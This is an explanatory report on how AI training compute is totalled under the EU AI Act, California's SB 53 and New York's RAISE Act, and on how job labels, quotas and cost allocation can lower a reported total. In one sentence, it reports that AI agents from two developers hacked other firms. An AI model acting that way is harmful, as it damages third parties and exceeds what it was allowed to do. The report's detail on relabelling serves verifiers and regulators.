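# Booking AI training compute as research, evaluation or inference in internal accounts

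## Reported training totals and how a label can change them

Training compute is the amount of computation used to build an AI model. Developers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers use it as a rough sign of a model's likely capability because developers can estimate it before training begins and models that took more of it have generally performed better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how the EU uses this measure. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

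A developer calculates a model's training compute from its own records, in which every job on the cluster has a label such as training, research, evaluation or inference. Only jobs with certain labels count towards the total, so changing a job's label can lower the total even though the model and the work the chips did stay the same.

### Chips, hours and utilisation

Erben and colleagues describe two ways of arriving at the number. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

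training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

A chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, it is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format and roughly double that in 8-bit. No job reaches the peak, because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves, typically 20 to 60% for language-model training. Cluster records often give usage in chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

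The parameter method instead starts from the model's design. It counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text) processed in training. By this method, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across 23 comparisons, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With either method, someone at the company first has to decide which stages of the work to include.

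### Training, inference, evaluation and experiments

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. This second stage alternates between generating rollouts, which are attempts at a task that a grader then scores, and running learner updates, which use the scored rollouts to change the weights.

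Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question. Evaluation is usually inference on test questions that show what the model can do. Most experiments are smaller training runs that test an idea, and the developer discards the weights afterward. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) also count synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and models that the company never releases as work surrounding a final training run. As the title indicates, this surrounding work accounts for most of the spending.

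Whether compute is technically training or inference does not determine whether it belongs in a reported training total. Developers commonly leave experiments out of the total, even though they involve training, because the resulting weights are not in the released model. A rollout is technically inference, since no weights change while the model generates text, but the next learner update cannot happen without it.

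### The total as a sum over labels

Two sums describe the situation:

reported total = compute of all the jobs for the model whose label counts as training

fleet total = compute of all jobs, whatever their label

Moving a job of *c* FLOP from a label that counts toward the reported training total to one that does not lowers that total by *c*. The fleet total, chip-hours and bill stay the same because the job used the same chips for the same time. Relabelling here means recording compute that helped build a model, for whatever reason, under a category that the reported total leaves out.

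The label matters so much because it is hard to check against what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that large training runs and other AI workloads both consist of basic arithmetic operations, which makes them hard to tell apart at the level of the chip.

Labels also serve purposes other than regulatory reporting, and a label that is right for one purpose can mislead for another. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company log all its workloads under four types: R&D, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. Each entry would give the user, the kind of chip, the time window and the GPU-hours (chip-hours on graphics processors, the usual AI chips). Internal inference includes evaluations, in-house coding agents and reinforcement learning rollouts. For inference,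 Dean and Larsen add a separate field for whether the output feeds into training. A training total would need that field, because a total based on workload type alone would leave out rollouts that were correctly logged as internal inference.

### The example developer

Consider a hypothetical company, the example developer, with 100,000 chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run all year at 40% utilisation. In a year of about 31.5 million seconds the fleet performs

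100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This fleet is modest by current standards. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The example developer builds one model during the year. The table gives the compute for each stage and the total under each way of booking the rollouts.

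| Work | Chip-hours | FLOP | Reported, rollouts booked as training | Reported, rollouts booked as inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 52 million | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Learner updates | 10 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Rollouts | 14 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| Model total | 76 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole fleet, one year | 876 million | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | – | – |

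The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if the rollouts are included in its training total, but not if they are counted as inference. The rollouts are 1.6% of the fleet's computation that year, and would be less than 0.1% in a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the rollouts cost the company between $21 million and $42 million under either label.

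The example simplifies by applying one utilisation rate to everything. Denain and Wu assume much lower rates for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. At 10% utilisation, the same rollouts would take about 56 million chip-hours instead of 14 million, so their share of the fleet's time and cost would be considerably larger than their share of its FLOP.

Whether a label changes a model's classification depends on how close the model's total is to the threshold. The example developer had to move a little over 9% of the model's compute out of the training total to get below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rollouts made up 18%. A model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same proportions would stay above the threshold even if the company excluded all reinforcement learning compute. Relabelling the rollouts also makes no difference at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because even the example model's lower count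 is about nine times that figure.

Some real models probably lie near 10²⁶. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. The statement did not specify which stages of training the figure covered, but the next day LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish had clarified that it includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If the figure had covered only pre-training, the statement could have been true even if the models' total training compute was well over 10²⁶. Nothing in either account suggests that Anthropic mislabelled anything, and McCandlish argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which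 would bring more of the company's models under regulation.

### Permitted omissions, unclear boundaries and false labels

The example developer's log lists rollouts as inference, which could have three explanations. The rule may allow the company to leave this work out of its training total, the rule may be unclear, or the company may know that the label is false. A verifier who treats all three the same way will either accuse honest companies or excuse those that knowingly mislabel their work.

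Every counting standard permits some omissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that companies leave out discarded branches of a model. It also recommends leaving out recomputation, in which the system repeats calculations to save memory, because the extra operations don't make the model more capable. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For the example developer, 5% is 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so using the whole allowance would still leave a reported total of about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

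Erben and colleagues propose a wider tolerance. A provider could certify that the techniques it has not itemised come to less than 20% of the total, and would have to count them only if the authority asked. The example developer's rollouts, at 18%, would fall within that limit. But the proposal also has a rule for including computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state, which describes rollouts well. Under such a standard, the company could in good faith leave the rollouts out of its itemised account, and whether it reports a figure above or below 10²⁶ would depend on whether the tolerance is 5% or 20%.

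Boundaries are unclear where a rule does not settle whether a kind of work counts, or where authoritative readings conflict. Synthetic data is the clearest example. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute that generates reusable synthetic data, because other models could train on the same data. They also acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before deployment and should therefore count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and reward models (which score outputs during training) to the techniques that often go uncounted. Two companies with identical models could therefore arrive at different totals without either recording anything untrue. A company that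 always picks the reading with the lower total can be criticised for its judgement, but that is different from falsification. If the company stated in writing which reading it adopted, an outsider could recalculate the total using the other.

A label is false only if the company knows that the rule counts its rollouts and records them under another heading to keep them out of the total. The log line may look the same as in an honest case. Evidence that can distinguish the two includes the guidance staff received, what they wrote to one another, and whether the label changed after somebody calculated that the model would cross the threshold.

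In a large organisation, it is hard to say who has to know that a label is false. Dean and Larsen write that the risks to any published breakdown of compute include deception by executives and internal conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. They also expect some misclassification without explicit deception, as staff under pressure to meet a target resolve doubtful cases in whichever way helps them meet it. This is hard to classify as either an unclear boundary or a false label, and a regulator would probably have to look at whether anyone at the company had noticed it and let it stand.

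### The public record

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer knowingly mislabelled compute to lower a reported training total, but researchers have described the practice as a risk. One of Erben and colleagues' two main concerns about compliance is that providers may under-report to avoid the obligations attached to the threshold. A year earlier, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* that self-reporting by AI companies might be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results were growing. They added that a company should not be able to escape oversight by categorising its compute use as internal provision.

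Regulators have also had little time to bring a case. The EU's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On a separate matter, the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this investigation as the first test of the rules.

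The absence of a known case is weak evidence that the practice does not occur, because outsiders have seldom had the means to find one. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. A regulator that receives figures can compare a hardware estimate with a parameter estimate, but Erben and colleagues concede that this would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. The example developer's two possible totals differ by a factor of 1.22, which is less than the average gap between the two methods when reporting is honest. An investigator would need the job records to find a false label, and companies have only begun to discuss that kind of access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute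 and said that it plans to embed outside evaluators, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

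## What reporting rules count as training compute

Three laws make a developer's duties depend on a training compute total: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has published a list of what belongs in the EU total and what a company may leave out. California and New York describe their totals in the same single sentence, which has no exclusions. A job can therefore belong in the EU total while its status under the state laws is unsettled, so a verifier has to know which total a company was calculating before calling a label false.

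### The EU's cumulative total

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

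Any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the learner updates in reinforcement learning. If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that trained those weights counts too. The compute for generating synthetic data that the public cannot access also counts, including for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

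The rule on discarded samples can change a reported total considerably. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. If a model with 500 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, the generation takes 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU threshold. If the developer keeps a tenth of those tokens and counts only the ones it keeps, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP.

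The Commission also lists compute that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research, or failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the company discards;
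- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- recomputation to save memory.

The entries on distillation and auxiliary models cover only the training of those other models. A parent model that writes text to train a smaller model is generating synthetic data, and that compute counts unless the text is public. Running a reward model to score rollouts is not on the list, so the general rule applies and the compute probably counts.

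Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that other models could reuse, whereas the Commission's guidelines distinguish between public and private data. A private dataset that a company could use for a dozen models counts toward the total under the guidelines but would not under the proposal.

Erben and colleagues also explain why a rule that separates training from inference soon becomes outdated. In self-play, the method behind the game-playing system AlphaZero, a model generates training data by playing against itself, so much of the computation is technically inference. Language-model developers have begun to use similar methods. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, when most developers still used theirs mainly for pre-training. They recommend counting everything that directly contributes to parameter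 updates by default and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. They also warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but keep compute out of the count.

The total keeps growing after pre-training ends. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf, so the compute a contractor uses for post-training still counts. An unrelated company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

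A company can miscount its training compute by mistake if it uses the wrong definition. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission's indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, it must use the broader cumulative total. A company that reused the narrower figure for the higher threshold would leave out the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

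Providers should report the total to two significant figures, and may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This is wider than the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum accepts or the 20% that Erben and colleagues propose. The margin is for uncertainty in the estimate and does not permit a company to drop a category it knows counts, but a reader can't tell from the reported number whether the estimate was imprecise or a category was dropped. If the example developer reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin would extend to 1.17 × 10²⁶, which includes the true total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions, and a verifier would have to look for the missing rollouts in that documentation.

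Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring compute for as long as the model exists. A verifier can also ask for the pre-run estimate and compare it with a later figure. The comparison is useful because the provider made the estimate before knowing how close the final total would come to the threshold.

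### The totals in California and New York

The threshold in both state laws has the same form as one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in a law firm's summary, DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include computing for "the original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding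 foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this wording.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. That version also covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation. The amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

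Learner updates count because both laws name reinforcement learning. Neither law mentions rollouts, though "computing for" reinforcement learning naturally includes them. A company could argue that generating text is inference and that only the updates train the model. That argument is much harder to make under the EU guidelines, since rollouts are private model output on which the model then trains. Whether rollouts count affects the example developer's classification only at the 10²⁶ threshold, which is used by the two laws and not by the more explicit EU guidelines.

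The states count both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. The Commission wants every operation counted equally whatever its floating-point precision, but does not mention integers. Some chips support integer arithmetic, and if a developer used it for part of the training, that part would count in California, but it is unclear whether it would count in the EU.

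The definitions may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the meaning of "frontier model". The AGORA text directs it to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify which models are covered. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and a fellow lawmaker proposed strengthening the RAISE Act in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026). But a federal executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

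### The rules applied to eight activities

The table applies the guidelines and the state laws to eight kinds of work. California and New York share a column because their wording is the same. "Unclear" means the text does not name the activity and no general rule settles whether it counts.

| Activity | EU guidelines, 10²⁵ threshold | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
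| Abandoned runs | Not counted, unless weights or data are reused | Unclear |
| Rollouts | Counted | Unclear, probably counted |
| Learner updates | Counted | Counted |
| Teacher outputs for distillation | Counted, unless public | Unclear |
| Data filtering | Unclear, probably counted | Unclear |
| Evaluation | Not counted | Unclear, probably not counted |
| Red-teaming | Not counted | Unclear, probably not counted |

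Under the EU rules, compute from an abandoned run doesn't count as training compute if the company deletes the weights and keeps only what its researchers learned. If the company later starts another model from one of the run's checkpoints, the compute used to train that checkpoint counts toward the new model's total.

Under the state laws, the "original training run" of a released model probably excludes separate runs that the company abandoned, but arguably includes any part of the run that engineers rolled back after an error. A company that abandons a run may still be covered by SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and counts compute that the developer intended to use.

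Data filtering usually means running a small model over a large body of text to select training data. The Commission does not mention it, but the general rule suggests counting this compute because better data makes a better model. The treatment of discarded synthetic samples also supports counting it. Training the filter itself would fall under the exclusion for auxiliary models. The state laws are difficult to apply here because filtering normally happens before the training run starts.

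### Where the contribution test fails to decide

The Commission's general rule amounts to a test of contribution, in which a verifier traces where a computation's output went. The compute counts if the output changed the weights or was private and became training data. It does not count if people only read the output and learned from it. The test gives a clear answer when each output has one destination that is known at the time of the job.

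A job's outputs are often put to a different use later. Suppose a team red-teams a model and correctly files the job as evaluation. Three months later, another team trains the model on the transcripts. The red-teaming compute now belongs in the training compute total because it generated private synthetic data. To keep the total correct, the company would have to link datasets to the jobs that produced them and revise old entries. A company without such links could undercount without meaning to.

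Customer conversations raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer trains a new model on answers that its chatbot gave to paying users, those answers are model-generated data that the public cannot access. Read literally, the guidelines count the compute that produced them toward the new model's total, even though the company would have run those jobs anyway to serve customers. The Commission may not have intended this, but its list of exclusions does not include such compute.

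A third difficulty is distinguishing a discarded sample from a failed experiment. Compute for the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example counts, while compute for a synthetic data experiment that fails and contributes nothing to the model does not. Suppose a developer generates five batches with five different prompts, discards four and trains on the fifth. This could be one process with heavy selection, in which case all five batches count, or four failed experiments followed by a success, in which case only the fifth does. The jobs would look identical in a log, so evidence of how the developer planned the work would help, such as a document written in advance that lists the five batches as candidates for selection.

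The exclusion for lessons "learnt by humans" keeps small runs out of the total when a researcher studies them and changes the training recipe. If an AI agent runs the experiments and adjusts the recipe itself, that wording no longer fits, and the general rule would seem to count the experiments. A company that automates its research could then have a much larger total, even if its final training run is unchanged.

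The guidelines also have no method for dividing compute between models. If three models train on one private dataset, each model's total should include all the forward passes that generated it. Each total would be correct, but their sum would exceed the computation that the chips performed. An investigator who compares the sum of a company's declared totals with its chip fleet has to subtract the repeated counts first.

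### Who can demand the records

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had powers that include requesting information, evaluating models and requiring corrective measures. For compute labels, the most useful is the power to request information under Article 91. The Office can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, which must state the computational resources used for training under Annex XI of the Act. It can also request further information needed to assess compliance, which could include job records. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that replies with incorrect or misleading information, so a knowingly false total would itself be grounds for a fine.

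The evaluation power in Article 92 is less direct, because it gives access to the model and not to the cluster's history. An evaluation can still provide a reason to ask for records. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They also note that cloud companies hold metadata that an outsider could use to estimate a run's size, but that the AI Act does not clearly entitle the authorities to obtain it. This leaves a gap in the oversight of any developer that rents its chips.

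If a provider fails to notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the provider's duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

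The state laws are much weaker on this point. Neither gives an agency an express right to inspect compute records or requires a developer to disclose its training total. The transparency report under SB 53 covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that believed its model was below 10²⁶ operations would not have to file that report, and the state would have no declared figure to check. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit would let the state seek internal records through discovery, but the Attorney General would first need grounds to sue.

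An employee might provide those grounds. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs, or an accountant who assigns them to cost centres, may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision.

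New York has more room to ask for figures later. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the office can require more information and adopt further reporting rules. It can charge $1,000 a day for an uncorrected false statement in the filing. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties and $3 million for each later one. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

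Outside auditors could see records that regulators have no clear right to inspect. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted law does not require them. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law takes effect in 2027 and requires annual independent audits. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, says these audits cover safety practices. Those practices need not include how a company counts compute.

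## How a job gets its label and its budget code

A company that has to total its training compute starts from labels that engineers and accountants attached for their own purposes. Getting from a job to that total takes six steps. A user submits the job under a project and a queue, the scheduler records it, a usage system prices the chip-hours, and the company charges them to a cost centre (a unit in its accounts). Finance then allocates the cost of shared and idle chips, and someone compiles the figure for the regulator. People can accidentally mislabel the work at any step.

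Suppose an engineer at the example developer submits a job that generates rollouts on 1,024 chips for ten hours. The job uses 10,240 chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The company's rollouts for the year amount to nearly 1,400 jobs of this size.

### Submitting the job

Slurm is a free program that assigns jobs to machines on a cluster. Users name an account, usually a project or department, and a partition, which is a group of machines with its own queue. If a user leaves out the account, Slurm fills in that user's default, according to the *sacctmgr* manual page from SchedMD, the company that supports Slurm. An engineer who recently moved from the serving team to post-training may still have the old team's account as a default. The 10,240 chip-hours would then be booked to serving without anyone choosing that label.

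Slurm can also record a workload characterization key (WCKey), a label that cuts across accounts. SchedMD's *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management* gives the example of two university departments working on one climate model. Usage can be reported by account for each department and by key for the whole project. If the user doesn't choose a key, Slurm enters a default with an asterisk in front, so readers can tell that the user didn't choose it. A misspelt key creates a new label, which splits the project's usage across two lines of the report.

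Sites can set Slurm to reject jobs with an unknown account or key, but SchedMD's *Resource Limits* says this setting is off by default. The chip designer SiFive ran Slurm without it, according to Schoenfelder (2021) in *Can slurm accounts be used without slurm users*. SiFive's scripts named an account for each job so that the company could track usage by team and type of job. Many users had no registered link to those accounts, and some jobs that had certainly run were missing from the database. SchedMD's support engineer explained that Slurm books such a job to the user's default account. If the user has no account, the job goes to the top-level account and Slurm doesn't record it in the database.

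A new label also leaves earlier jobs unmarked. In *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey*, Nielsen (2026) asked about introducing voluntary keys on a university cluster, and SchedMD replied that they would apply only to jobs started after the change. If an AI company added a key for regulatory reporting in July, its jobs from January to June would not have that label.

In Kubernetes, which runs packaged software across many machines, a label is a short name-value pair. With Kueue, an add-on that queues jobs, a user sets the label `kueue.x-k8s.io/queue-name` and can add `kueue.x-k8s.io/priority-class`, as the cloud company Verda's manual shows. A queue may stand for a team or a purpose. In Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE*, two teams each have a queue. In Alauda's *Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*,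 one queue is for inference and the other for training. A verifier therefore needs to know how a company set up its queues before interpreting their names.

### What the scheduler records

The table shows part of a Slurm record for the example job. The field names come from SchedMD's manual page for `sacct`, the command that displays job records. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Who or what sets it |
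|---|---|---|
| Account | posttraining | The user, or a default |
| WCKey | *assistant | A default, as the asterisk shows |
| Partition | serving | The user, to get a certain group of machines |
| QOS | low | The user, from the service levels an administrator allows |
| Priority | 1200 | Slurm, to order the queue |
| NodeList | 128 machine names | Slurm, when it assigns the machines |
| AllocTRES | 1,024 GPUs | Slurm, when it assigns the machines |
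| Elapsed | 10:00:00 | Slurm, from the start and end times |
| SubmitLine | The submission command | Slurm, from what the user typed |
| WorkDir | A folder path | The user's choice of where to run the job |
| Comment | "nightly batch" | The user, as a note |

AllocTRES and Elapsed together give the 10,240 chip-hours. No field records whether the job changed a model's weights or what became of its output, although the command and the folder may give clues to someone rebuilding a total from logs. The account suggests post-training, while the partition suggests serving. Both are accurate, because a post-training team ran the job on serving machines.

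Even the measured fields can be wrong. Slurm sometimes fails to record when a job ends, and administrators can then run a repair command that sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. A job that ran for three days would then be recorded as having no running time.

### Quotas and priorities

Users mostly care about a label because it affects how soon their job runs and whose quota it uses. In Slurm, an administrator can limit the chip-minutes an account can use. Once the account reaches the limit, Slurm holds its new jobs and, unless the site has chosen a safer setting, kills its running ones. A team that has nearly used up its quota therefore has a strong reason to run its next job under another account it can use.

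Priorities have a similar effect. According to Kueue's *Concepts*, Kueue lets queues borrow each other's unused quota and can evict a running job to make room for a higher-priority one or to return borrowed chips. Alauda's set-up gives inference a priority of 1,000 and training a priority of 10, presumably because customers are waiting for the inference. An engineer whose rollouts keep getting evicted from the training queue might submit them to the inference queue instead, and would probably not consider this mislabelling, since rollouts are technically inference.

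The counters behind quotas are also a poor source for a compute total. Slurm multiplies each job's running time by a usage factor before counting it against the quota. Each service level has its own factor, normally 1. If an administrator set it to 0.5 to encourage people to use spare chips, the example job would use only 5,120 chip-hours of quota, and at a factor of 0 it would use none. The counters also usually shrink over time so that old jobs count for less. A compliance officer who added them up could undercount heavily even if every label was right.

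### Pricing the hours and charging them

The usage system multiplies chip-hours by an internal price. At $2 per chip-hour, the example job costs $20,480. Which budget covers that amount depends on whether the company uses chargeback or showback. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending, defines chargeback as sending the expense to the department's own profit and loss account. With showback, the department sees its costs, but the company pays them from a central budget.

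Chargeback gives managers a reason to check labels, but mainly for errors that overcharge them. A serving manager who is charged $20,480 for another team's rollouts will probably complain, while the post-training manager who escaped the charge has little reason to notice. Under showback, neither manager loses money, so a wrong label is more likely to stay in place. A verifier might therefore find more disputes and corrections under chargeback, which alone would not indicate manipulation.

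Engineering and finance usually share control over these labels. In the FinOps Foundation's *Allocation*, engineers decide how and when to attach metadata to resources, and finance decides which units of the organisation bear the costs. Finance may want spending divided into R&D and cost of goods sold (the direct cost of providing a product to customers), while engineers may want it divided by application. Several versions of the allocation rules can be in force at once, so the same job can be counted as R&D in one report and as part of a chatbot application in another.

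Ledger amounts also differ from actual usage because of timing. According to the FinOps Foundation's *Invoicing & Chargeback*, cloud invoices usually arrive 3 to 12 days after the month ends, and accountants may have to close the books before then. In that case, they enter an estimate and are supposed to correct it later, but organisations with less developed processes skip the correction. In one of the foundation's examples, a department used $200,000 of cloud services but was charged $180,000 in the ledger. At $2 per chip-hour, an investigator working from that ledger would calculate 90,000 chip-hours instead of 100,000.

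If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's invoice can confirm the 10,240 chip-hours but not what the company did with the rollouts. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also recognise some types of work from basic technical data, but would need access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as the kind of training data.

### Shared, borrowed and idle chips

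Many companies need more chips to serve customers during the day than at night. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says, in a 2025 text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, that it runs its inference service on all of its machines at peak hours and moves some of them to research and training at night.

The label on this night work depends on whether the accounting system charges by job or by machine pool. Suppose the example developer lends 8,000 serving chips to a training team for eight hours every night, which comes to 23 million chip-hours a year, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A system that charges by job will book this compute as training, but one that charges by machine pool will wrongly book it as serving. That error alone is larger than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP the company used for all its rollouts. OpenCost, a specification for measuring Kubernetes costs, supports totals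 by job, label, namespace (a team's area of the cluster) and whole cluster, so one company could easily produce both figures.

A job can also change purpose while it runs. An engineer might hold 512 chips for a week in a single job, spend two days testing a new training method, and use the other five to train the model that the company later releases. Slurm records the whole job under one account, so whichever account the engineer named at the start, the label is wrong for part of the week.

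Idle chips cost money too, and finance often spreads that cost by formula. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Shared Cloud Costs* describes an even split, fixed percentages that are seldom updated, and variable percentages based on a regular measurement. The table shows how an even split and two possible measurements would divide 6 million unused chip-hours from one month, assuming research submitted 70% of the jobs, serving 20% and training 10%.

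| Millions of chip-hours | Training | Research | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually used | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Charged, even split | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Charged, in proportion to hours used | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| Charged, in proportion to jobs submitted | 30.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 |

Training used 30 million chip-hours but is charged for 30.6 to 33 million, depending on which of the three formulas is used. Converting the extra 3 million chip-hours in the highest charge into FLOP would add 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations that no chip performed. Innocent errors can therefore raise a training total as well as lower it.

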